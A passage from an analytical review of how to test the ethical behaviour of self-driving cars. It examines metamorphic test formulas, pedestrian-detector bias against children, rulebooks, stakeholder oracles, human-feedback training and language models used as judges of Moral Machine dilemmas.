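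*p* stands for protected attributes, such as gender, age, skin tone and height, and *r* stands for all other attributes, such as speed. If two scenarios differ only in protected attributes, the car must produce the same trace in both.

**Humans before animals.**

∀ *s*: *c*(*s*) = (hum, pet) → Pr[HUM = 1] < Pr[PET = 1]

The function *c* gives the types of character in the scenario. HUM = 1 means that the car hits the human, PET = 1 means that it hits the pet, and Pr is the probability of each event. The car must be less likely to hit the human than the pet.

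**Fewer casualties.**

∀ *s*: *l*₁(*s*) < *l*₂(*s*) → Cas(π(*s*)) ≤ *l*₁(*s*)

There are *l*₁ people in one lane and *l*₂ in the other, and Cas is the number of casualties the car causes. With one person in the first lane and three in the second, the car may cause at most one casualty. The people in the two lanes must not differ in other attributes, such as age or gender.

**Regard for traffic rules.**

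∀ *s*: *v*₁(*s*) = True ∧ *v*₂(*s*) = False → Pr₁[HUM = 1] > Pr₂[HUM = 1]

The variable *v*₁ is True if the pedestrians in lane 1 are breaking a traffic rule, and Pr₁ is the probability that the car hits people in that lane. The variables *v*₂ and Pr₂ are the same for lane 2. The car must be more likely to hit the people who are breaking the rule.

Only the formula for equal treatment compares two scenarios. The other three state what the car should do in a single scenario, so they are closer to specified oracles than to metamorphic relations. The tester still has to decide on a moral answer and write it into each of these three formulas.

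The strict inequalities also have an unintended result: a car that stops in time and harms nobody fails the test, because its probabilities of hitting the human and the dog are both 0, and 0 is not less than 0. Replacing "<" with "≤" would let this car pass, but it would also pass a car that chose between the human and the dog by tossing a coin. It would be better to apply the formula only to scenarios where a collision is unavoidable.

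A more serious problem arises when principles conflict. Suppose two people are crossing against the signal in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other. The formula for traffic rules requires the car to be more likely to hit the two. A car that always minimises casualties hits the one, so it fails. If the formula for casualties also applies to this crash, no car can satisfy both. The tester could avoid the contradiction by applying each formula only when everything else is equal, but then neither would apply here and the test would give no result.

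*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethical testing should combine measurable outcomes with the judgements of the people affected. In their method, a person chooses which of two outcomes they prefer, and a program uses these choices to look for revealing test scenarios. Unlike fixed relations like these, the program can learn how a person trades one goal against another. But the result depends on whose preferences it learns, and in their experiments a language model answered in place of people. They tried the method on power supply, firefighting drones and traffic routes, but not on crashes.

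### The two simulated crashes

Tang and colleagues' method runs as a loop:

1. Select source scenarios from an existing pool.
2. Create follow-up scenarios by changing the protected attributes, the types of character, the number of people in each lane, or whether they obey the traffic rules.
3. Run both sets in a simulator.
4. Check the traces against the formulas. Save any scenarios that reveal a violation, and use the other results to guide further changes.

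A text file describes each scenario. One example specifies a map of San Francisco, a 2017 Lincoln, a male pedestrian called Presley and a female pedestrian called Pamela. To test for gender bias, a tester can exchange the two names and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The exchange is needed because Presley and Pamela start in different places and apparently walk at different speeds, which could also affect how the car treats them.

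Tang and colleagues demonstrated the method on the driving software built into VTD, a commercial simulator. They started the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, to make a collision unavoidable. In one scenario, a woman was on a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car and a girl was in the lane to the left. The car tended to hit the girl rather than the woman. In the other, a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian. They present both results as evidence of moral problems.

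The ICSE (2025) conference programme lists the work as an 18-minute workshop talk. The paper illustrates the method rather than measuring how often a driving system fails, and it does not report the number of runs for either crash.

### How widely shared are the principles?

**Equal treatment** has broad support when people differ in gender or fitness. For age, it conflicts with the results of the Moral Machine, one of Tang and colleagues' own sources. In surveys that let people choose to ignore age, such as Bigman and Gray's, support for doing so ranged from a minority to a large majority. German law answers the question for testers in Germany, but testers elsewhere can't answer it by appealing to a shared belief in fairness.

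**Humans before animals** is the best supported of the four, both in the Moral Machine and in German law. Tang and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that almost all respondents had this preference, since the national figures are 65% to 85% of choices. Their example also differs from the Moral Machine's cases, where the animals were cats and dogs. It involves a boar, which can weigh as much as an adult person, and hitting one at 100 km/h could injure the car's passengers.

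The principle of **fewer casualties** has majority support in almost every survey. But Tang and colleagues cite the German commission's guidelines as a source without mentioning that its members were divided over sacrificing one person to save several.

**Regard for traffic rules** has the weakest support. In the Moral Machine, the preference for people crossing legally was modest in some countries, and only a slim majority of Americans in Bigman and Gray's second study favoured them. The 86% comes from a single dilemma and may partly reflect a preference for going straight. The formula also requires more than the principle does, because a car could take a pedestrian's behaviour into account, for example by expecting a jaywalker to keep running, without being more willing to hit that person.

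Even if most people accept each principle in a test, most may not accept all of them. If 80% of people accept each of four principles, and their opinions on one are unrelated to their opinions on the others, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% accept all four. In practice the opinions are probably related, so the true figure could be higher. But if a car fails the test for violating any of the four, people have to accept all four to accept the test.

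### Did the car discriminate against the girl?

A single crash cannot show that a car violated equal treatment, because the formula compares two scenarios. The tester has to swap the two people and run the test again, as with the German ban on distinctions by age. If the car hits exactly one of them in each run, there are four possible results.

| Woman ahead, girl to the left | Girl ahead, woman to the left | Likely explanation |
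|---|---|---|
| Hits the girl | Hits the woman | The car swerves left, whoever is there |
| Hits the woman | Hits the girl | The car stays in its lane |
| Hits the girl | Hits the girl | The car favours adults or detects children less well |
| Hits the woman | Hits the woman | The car favours children |

If the woman and the girl swap places between two runs, a car that always swerves left or always stays in its lane treats them equally, yet it hits the girl in one of the runs. Tang and colleagues report only the arrangement with the woman ahead. The car left its lane and hit the girl, but it may have been steering away from the nearest obstacle. Hitting the woman in both runs would violate equal treatment as much as hitting the girl in both, although most Moral Machine respondents would probably prefer that the car hit the woman.

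The swap must change nothing except the protected attribute, which is difficult. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that changing sensitive attributes can create unrealistic tests and false alarms. For example, a test with a small child who walks as fast as an adult would be unrealistic. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in camera images and found that they were more likely to miss people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. Replacing a walking woman with a girl who is standing still could therefore affect the car's behaviour for reasons unrelated to age.

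### Repeated runs and tolerances

Requiring identical traces would also fail some impartial cars. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups discuss a self-driving dilemma, follows critics of forced choice such as Bigman and Gray by including an option to treat all lives equally, which it describes as randomisation. A car that followed this rule would swerve in some runs and go straight in others, so its traces would differ even if it ignored age completely. A better relation compares probabilities:

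Pr[car swerves | girl to the left] = Pr[car swerves | woman to the left]

Estimating a probability takes repeated runs, so the formulas for animals and traffic rules, which already contain probabilities, also need them. Suppose a car hits the pedestrian instead of the boar in six out of ten runs. A car that chose at random would hit the pedestrian at least six times in 38% of such experiments, so this result is weak evidence of a preference. Hitting the pedestrian at least nine times would be stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance in only about 1% of experiments.

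Some simulators always produce the same trace from the same starting conditions, so repeating a run adds no information. The tester has to vary the speeds, distances and positions instead. The resulting probability depends on the mix of scenarios, so the tester should choose the mix before seeing the results.

Even a car that does not choose at random may take a slightly different path in two runs, so the tester needs a tolerance. *DeepTest* notes that a strict relation produces many false alarms and a loose one misses real faults. It therefore allowed the steering angle to vary by about as much as the driving model's usual error on the original images. A high tolerance can almost eliminate the reported failures. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a steering model, the share of tests that exposed a failure fell from more than a third at the lowest tolerance to 0.4% at the highest.

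A moral test should compare both whom the car hits and how fast it hits them, but it could ignore small differences in path and speed. A test that compared only whom the car hits would miss a car that brakes hard for a woman and gently for a girl.

Tang and colleagues report neither a swapped run nor a tolerance, and they leave the cause of a violation to later analysis.

The cause matters because a car cannot base a decision on age if its software labels both the woman and the girl as "pedestrian". If such a car still hits girls more often, its detector may be missing them. A tester can check this by giving the planning software both people's exact positions instead of camera images. If the difference disappears, it came from the perception software, and engineers need to improve the detector rather than the car's moral priorities.

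### Children whom the software misses

Testing directly how well a car detects pedestrians is a moral test that doesn't involve a dilemma. Nobody has to decide whether a child's life matters more than an adult's, because detecting the child better does not require the car to hit the adult. People who want cars to spare the young and people who want cars to ignore age can both object to a detector that misses children more often than adults.

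As support for equal treatment, Tang and colleagues cite a finding that detectors miss children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults. It comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, who tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the age and gender of the pedestrians, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The study counted a pedestrian as detected if the box drawn by the software overlapped sufficiently with the correct one. The miss rate is

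miss rate = missed pedestrians / all pedestrians in the group.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate for children was about 85% higher.

The gap ranged from 13 to 30 percentage points depending on the detector, and more accurate detectors did not necessarily have a smaller one. Faster RCNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults but 26% of children.

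Li and colleagues think the detectors may miss children more often than adults mainly because children are smaller, and small figures give the software less information. The labelled images contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the detection gap remained when they reduced the number of adults to a fifth. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, though the figure for children is based on only about 70 children.

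The differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller. Overall, the miss rate was 1.19 percentage points higher for women than for men, which was not statistically significant, but the gap at night was 3.37 points, which was significant. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, an announcement about an earlier version of the study, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. In the later version, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, by 0.44 points on average.

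Other studies support the result for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the simulator CARLA to control the conditions more closely. The researchers filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and compared types wearing similar clothes. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector always had more trouble with children. The gaps between groups tended to shrink as the fog got thicker and detection got worse overall. Since a detector that misses nearly everyone would also have small gaps, the tester should set a maximum miss rate for every group as well as a limit on the gaps.

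Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested newer software, including versions of the detector YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, but measured the effect of posture, not age. Their results show that miss rates depend on the minimum confidence score the software needs to report a pedestrian. The most accurate detector missed 1.2% of people with no minimum and 10.8% with a minimum of 0.75. With a lower minimum, the software detects more people but normally also raises more false alarms, and a car that brakes for pedestrians who are not there can endanger the traffic behind it. The tester has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer children.

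A miss in one image does not mean the car would hit the child, because a car takes many images per second and may have other sensors. But at 50 km/h, a car that detects a child half a second later than it would detect an adult travels another 7 metres before it can start braking. It may therefore hit a child when it would have avoided an adult.

### Who gets to cross the road?

Equal treatment is also easier to test in everyday driving, where the car can stop for everyone. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians. A car that imitates human drivers could learn their bias.

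Yoldas and colleagues tested language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They collected 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added information about the pedestrian, such as gender, age or disability, to each description and asked the model whether the car should stop. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so the test applies the equal-treatment relation without an unavoidable crash.

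The results varied greatly between models. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of those described as female, and only 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, but slightly less often (95%) for paralysed pedestrians. For GPT-4o, most differences were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point. These are mostly small models answering questions about text, so the percentages do not predict how any car on the road behaves.

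Testing models that work from images was harder, because Yoldas and colleagues could not find photographs of the same scene with only the pedestrian changed. Instead, they had each model predict the pedestrian's characteristics and compared these predictions with its decisions to stop. They acknowledge that this method is less robust, because the scenes could differ in other ways. GPT-4o refused to make the predictions, so they could not test it this way. A safeguard against classifying people by ethnicity or religion can therefore make it harder to check whether a model discriminates.

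A test of equal treatment would be more suitable if it required the car to give every group enough time and space to cross safely, rather than to behave identically toward them all. The car may need to wait longer for someone in a wheelchair, and most people would want it to slow down more near a small child, so the test should allow extra care for those who need it.

There is some evidence that people agree more about ordinary driving than about crashes. The researcher Veljko Dubljević says that philosophers from rival schools all reached the same conclusions about moral decisions in driving (NC State, 2025). Philosophers may not be representative of the general public, and Dubljević says the next step is to test broader populations.

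These tests can detect unfair treatment only of people who appear in them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) found that most programs that create test scenarios with image-generating models do not account for the diversity of vulnerable road users, which can make a set of tests "technically diverse but ethically incomplete". Tang and colleagues' method starts from an existing pool of scenarios, so a tester would have to add children, wheelchair users and other missing groups to that pool before a pass could count as evidence that the car treats them fairly.

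## Can an oracle be adapted to each place or learned from its people?

When widely shared principles conflict, testing a car against them gives no clear verdict, so a tester who needs one could stop looking for a single standard. Engineers have proposed ranking a car's rules differently in different countries, letting each affected group have its own oracle, and training a model on people's judgements. But somebody still has to choose whose views the oracle follows, and a car can then pass simply by matching those views.

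### Reordering the rules for each country

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0, which measures how badly the outcome breaks the rule. A value of 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit. If the car has to speed for a good reason, it still breaks the rule least by doing so as briefly as possible.

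A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. An outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-priority rule less badly. If the order ranks all the rules one above another, the car compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties.

In a rulebook that ranks collisions above speeding, no amount of speeding can outweigh a collision. It can in the scoring language designed by Evans and colleagues, which adds up points. If a tester chose to subtract 5 points for a collision and 1 point for each moment of speeding, six moments of speeding would lose more points than a collision.

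In an example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle is in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it (path *a*), squeeze past inside the lane (*b*), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (*c*), or cross it and take a longer way round (*d*). A 1 in the table means the path breaks the rule.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
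| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a short path | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

The rule against getting blocked comes first and the rule about short paths last. Suppose that people in one country care more about staying in the lane, while people in another care more about keeping clear of obstacles. Swapping these two rules changes the ranking from best to worst:

- Lane first: *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*
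- Clearance first: *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*

When Censi and colleagues gave their planning software both rule orders, the car stayed in its lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other. A tester can turn the rulebook into an oracle by passing a car if no available path ranks above the one it took. Under this test, a car that squeezes past the obstacle passes in the first country and fails in the second.

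The order of the rules can also determine whom a car hits. In another experiment, the researchers made the software suddenly detect two nonexistent vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed but spare the driver who was obeying the rules.

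Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, not engineers, to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and would leave the remaining details to manufacturers. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Even with human safety fixed at the top, there are almost 40 million ways (11!) to order the other eleven groups, so a public debate could settle only the most important priorities directly.

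### Borders and minorities under a rulebook

Countries could share a base rulebook and each add their own priorities. Censi and colleagues prove that a local version cannot reverse a ranking set by the base if it only ranks rules that the base left unranked, merges rules of equal rank, or adds new rules at the bottom. A car that crosses a border would then change its behaviour only in cases that the base left open, so it would be more predictable than Pölzler's relativistic car, which follows local beliefs wherever it goes.

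The proof gives minorities less protection than it seems to. A rule at the bottom of the list decides ties, and two pedestrians who differ only in ethnicity may be tied on every other rule. A hostile majority could therefore add a rule against a minority without contradicting the base. The base rulebook cannot easily include a rule of equal treatment, because each rule scores a single outcome and a tester can detect discrimination only by comparing two outcomes. The countries would have to agree separately on which attributes local rules may not use.

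Even a rule that mentions no personal feature can favour one group. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. At the same impact speed, a light body normally absorbs less energy than a heavy one, so a car that followed this rule literally would hit a child to spare an adult. Their experiment used the car's speed at impact instead, which avoids the problem.

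If the manufacturer and the tester use the same rulebook, a failed test points to a defect in the software, such as a planner that failed to find a better path. But the test cannot reveal a bad priority in the rulebook, because the car and the oracle share it.

### A separate oracle for each group

Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose giving each group of stakeholders (people with an interest in how the car behaves) its own oracle. They provide a template for each of three ethical theories, and a group fills in the values.

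| Theory | What the group specifies | When the car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | The value of each action | Its last action is at most ε worse than the ideal one |
| Consequence-based | The value of actions given their effects on everyone involved | Its whole sequence of actions is at most ε worse than the ideal one |
| Virtue-based | The behaviour of an exemplary driver, or "robotic saint" | Everything it does is within ε of something the saint does, and the reverse |

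For the duty-based template, the condition is

Obj(ideal after α) − Obj(*a* after α) ≤ ε,

where α is what the car has perceived so far, *a* is its last action, Obj gives the value of an action and ε is the tolerance. The consequence-based template replaces the single action with a sequence and adds a model of the surroundings. For the virtue-based template, a program could learn the exemplary driver from recordings of real driving, with accidents as negative examples. A second virtue-based oracle checks whether the car's behaviour comes closer to the saint's over longer drives.

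Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the duty-based template using a car with an ambulance behind it. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. The third case in the table follows from the same values, and the tolerance is zero.

| What the car does | What else it could have done | Shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the ambulance (−1) | Give way and damage a car (−0.5) | 0.5 | Fail |
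| Blocks the ambulance (−1) | Give way and hit a pedestrian (−2) | 0 | Pass |
| Gives way and hits a pedestrian (−2) | Block the ambulance (−1) | 1 | Fail |

Another group may use different values. If a motorists' club set the value of damaging a car at −1.5, a self-driving car that blocked the ambulance to avoid a dented door would pass the test.

The numbers are necessary because the simplest scale in the proposal has only three values: forbidden, neutral and obligatory. If blocking an ambulance and hitting a pedestrian are both forbidden, neither counts as worse, and the car passes whichever it does. The plain collision rule has the same weakness.

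An oracle's scores also depend on the moral theory behind it. With the duty-based values above, blocking the ambulance scores −1 whether the patient has a broken finger or a cardiac arrest. A consequence-based oracle could score the two cases differently, but only if the tester knew the patient's condition.

### Correcting the oracle

People may find it hard to assign a number to how bad it is to hit a pedestrian, so Akintunde and colleagues let them correct the oracle's verdicts instead. A program generates scenarios, runs the car through them and applies the group's current oracle. The group then sees a selection of the passes and failures and marks any verdict it disagrees with. A learning program treats the marked verdicts as counterexamples and adjusts the oracle's values, and the cycle repeats.

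Suppose a car passes a test after blocking an ambulance when giving way would only have bruised a pedestrian, and ambulance crews reject the verdict. The program could then give minor injuries their own value above −1. The process ends when the group finds no more verdicts to reject. It improves the oracle rather than the car, so the car may still be failing most of its tests.

A group's agreement with the verdicts it has seen does not determine the values, so the group could still reject the next verdict. If damaging a car were valued at −0.9 and hitting a person at −10, all three verdicts in the table would stay the same. But suppose giving way would damage two cars and the values add up. Under the original values the total is −1, the same as for blocking the ambulance, so a car that gives way passes. Under the new values the total is −1.8, so the car fails.

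There is no single agreed ethical framework, and Akintunde and colleagues do not try to resolve disagreements between groups. They want people, especially those in groups with little influence over the design, to be able to examine their own concerns, discuss them with others and test cars that someone else has built. When a designer pools everyone's weights, a minority's view is lost in the average. With its own oracle, the minority can see exactly where a car departs from its view.

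However, that oracle has no authority of its own. If a car passes the motorists' oracle and fails the cyclists', a regulator has to decide whether to approve it. Someone also has to decide which groups to invite. Akintunde and colleagues call for including people with diverse backgrounds and relationships to the system, but that does not settle whether, for example, a town's residents count as one group or twenty. Since each oracle belongs to a group and not to a territory, the standard a car must meet changes at a border only if the authorities on the other side listen to different groups.

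The resulting test does examine the car, but only against one group's views, so the oracle would reproduce any prejudices that group has. The method is also still a proposal. Akintunde and colleagues were building a simulator to try it on self-driving cars, so they had no results on whether people judge consistently enough for the corrections to end.

### Training on human feedback

A designer can also train a program directly on people's choices. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, did this for a program that takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two student raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. From these answers the researchers trained a reward model,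 which gives each outcome a score *R* such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))).

The driving program then learned to choose actions with high scores. These scores made up 70% of its reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

To evaluate the program, Mbrice and colleagues compared its choices with a utilitarian rule, under which the right action is the one that harms the fewest pedestrians. It agreed with the rule in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and trained the program on a reward they had designed themselves, agreement peaked at 90.3%. (They also trained a "Kantian" version, but its correct answer was always to stay on course, so it only served to check that the training worked.)

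Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the program learned "human ethics as humans practice it". The evidence for this is weak. After training on human feedback, the program never swerved left, although swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have done better. A dislike of redirecting harm should count against swerving in either direction, yet the program still swerved right. At least part of the result may therefore come from a reward model that learned noise from two people's answers, a possibility the researchers partly acknowledge.

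The experiment also shows that a car's score depends on the standard the tester compares it with. The 42.5% measures agreement with a utilitarian rule, so a low score would not be a fault in a car meant to follow the raters. But if the tester built the oracle from the same raters' answers, a car trained on those answers would tend to pass, and the test would tend to miss any mistakes in the reward model. A fair test needs judgements from people whose answers the developer did not use for training. Here the researchers chose the group, and with only two raters nobody can tell a minority view from a personal quirk. The program also cannot adapt to a new place unless someone collects new answers there.

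### Language models as judges

Search programs can generate thousands of crashes, far more than a tester can show to a representative sample in every country. A language model could judge every crash cheaply if it answered as local people would. Researchers have tested this by giving models written versions of Moral Machine dilemmas and comparing their answers with people's.

The early studies, from 2024, found large differences between models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Many favoured the same side as people, but more strongly. For GPT-4, the AMCEs for sparing humans and for sparing more characters were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Updates could also reverse a model's judgement. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers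 over pedestrians with an AMCE of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. The share of choices that spared the pedestrians rose from about 15% to 85%. A tester who relied on this model would have had to throw out most earlier verdicts on such crashes.

The wording of the question mattered as well. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages to versions of Falcon, Gemini, Llama, GPT-3.5 and MPT. Llama 2 refused to answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 tended to save pets over humans and fewer people over more, and its choices were the furthest from human preferences. GPT-3.5 also preferred to save fewer people, although an earlier study had found the opposite. Vida and colleagues suspect the results differed because the earlier study asked which outcome was better for autonomous driving, while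 they only told the model to choose one.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, reached a very different result for Llama 3. They tested 19 models in 107 languages and asked each model to complete a sentence saying whom the car "should save". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was one of the three models whose preferences were closest to people's. The results probably differ because, in the study by Vida and colleagues, the model sometimes chose the group to save when it was supposed to choose the group the car would hit. That mistake would reverse its apparent preferences both for humans and for larger groups. A tester can catch such a misunderstanding by including cases with an obvious answer, such as one person against five when nothing else differs.

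Rewording a dilemma could change a model's answer even when the meaning stayed the same. Jin and colleagues rephrased dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models, and at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases. In the other cases, the verdict on a car could depend on the tester's wording.

### Language, country and persona

In both multilingual studies, the models' answers changed with the language, but not in the way that people's answers change between countries, so asking in Japanese may not give a tester Japanese judgements. None of the models that Vida and colleagues tested reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Jin and colleagues found that models did not generally do worse in languages with fewer speakers. For Llama 3.1, the distance from human preferences was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, on a scale from 0 (perfect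 agreement) to 2.45.

Language is also a poor proxy for country. Spain and Mexico share a language, so an oracle that relied on language alone would treat them alike. In a country with several languages, the same crash on the same road could get different verdicts depending on the language used. Jin and colleagues averaged across each country's languages, weighted by number of speakers, which gives small language groups little influence.

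Telling the model whom to imitate does not reliably help. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 fourteen personas, such as "a very religious person", and compared each with the corresponding group of Moral Machine respondents. With GPT-3.5, 13 of the 14 personas matched their group more closely than the model without a persona matched respondents in general. With GPT-4o, which already matched respondents better without a persona, eight of the 14 matched less closely. The progressive persona was the worst of these, because the model exaggerates political differences.

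Predicting how a group's answers divide is difficult on other subjects too. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers, including the Moral Machine. In simplified form, their score is

100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split),

so a perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. If 75% of people would spare a child and the model predicts 90%, its error is 15 points, compared with 25 for an even split, and it scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8 over all the sets. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agree but made them worse where people are divided, which are the cases where a tester most needs help. The models also had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, above all religious and ideological ones. A minority that relied on a model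 to represent it could therefore get a caricature.

### Do larger models know what each country thinks?

Larger models do come closer to people on average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, with up to about a trillion parameters. The distance *D* between a model's AMCEs and the human ones fell with the model's size *S* roughly as

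*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10.

A model ten times as large was thus about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. But Takemoto measured the distance from the worldwide average. A model that matched this average perfectly would give the same answer in every country, so it would not help adapt an oracle to a place.

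Ng and Kasneci tested whether models distinguish between countries. They turned Moral Machine dilemmas into decisions about whom a robot should help first, such as choosing between one wheelchair user and three in a burning hotel, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient in rehabilitation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made 57,600 such decisions, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

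For each pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model favoured, say, the larger group more often in the country where people have the stronger preference for it. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Over 864 comparisons, τ was 0.086, which means that only about 74 more pairs were in the right order than in the wrong one. Mistral Large did best, with 0.315. When the choice was between many and few, GPT-4o usually gave identical results for all four countries.

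Chance can explain part of this failure. The Moral Machine's national figures for saving more people differ by only a few percentage points, and each result in the audit rests on 100 answers. Even a model whose probability of giving each answer matched every country's percentages would sometimes put two countries in the wrong order. But chance does not explain why, in about half of all cases, a model gave the same answer all 100 times. People in every country are divided on these questions, so a model that never varies its answer leaves out the minority view completely.

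The models also did worse outside Western languages. They favoured the same side as local people and followed the order of the countries in about 31% of cases in English and 32% in Spanish, but only 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. Some of the success in English and Spanish was luck, because a model that always helps the larger group will seem to fit countries where people strongly prefer to help the larger group.

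Naming the country in the prompt was not enough to fix this, and asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made it worse. Only prompts that described the local tendency, for example that people there often favour saving the larger group, consistently helped. A tester who can write that description already knows the local preference and has little need to ask the model for it.

### Building a country from a panel

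Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to match a country's preferences without using its Moral Machine results. For each of 20 countries, they wrote four personas based on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Three personas represent young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. The language model answers each dilemma as each persona. The method then averages the answers and shifts the result towards its earlier decisions for the same country.

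The method brought all seven tested models closer to the countries' preferences. The improvement was 3% for the small Gemma-4-E2B and between 10% and 24% for the others, which included Llama 3.3, Magistral, Phi-4 and Qwen models. Phi-4 came closest, with an average distance of 0.346 over six attributes, or a typical error of 0.346/√6 ≈ 0.14 (14 percentage points) per attribute. The share of choices that spare the young differs by only about 16 points between the highest and lowest countries in the Moral Machine data. The model's typical error is therefore nearly as large as the biggest national difference it would need to detect.

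Most of the improvement also did not depend on using the right country's profile. The method brought Qwen2.5-7B's answers about 0.09 closer to people's. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the model the profile of a random country, or of the country least like the right one, it lost at most 0.003 of that gain. A larger Qwen model lost about 0.02. The panel probably helped mainly by making the answers less extreme, which brings a model closer to people in almost any country.

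Used as an oracle, the method would also make each verdict depend on the crashes the tester had run before. The tester could switch this part off, but it accounts for much of the improvement.

Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that "alignment is not legitimacy", because matching a majority does not show that the majority should decide. They add that national averages hide regional, indigenous, migrant and religious groups. For the two models they checked, at least one of the four personas lost out in just over half of the scenarios, by the method's internal measure. They recommend abstaining or asking a human when the panel strongly disagrees. An oracle can do this because it doesn't have to return a verdict on every test.

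All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may imitate particular countries better. A tester would still need a local survey to find out whether they do. The survey's results could themselves serve as the oracle for the crashes it covers, so a model would be useful for the other crashes, where nobody has checked whether local people agree with the model's answers.
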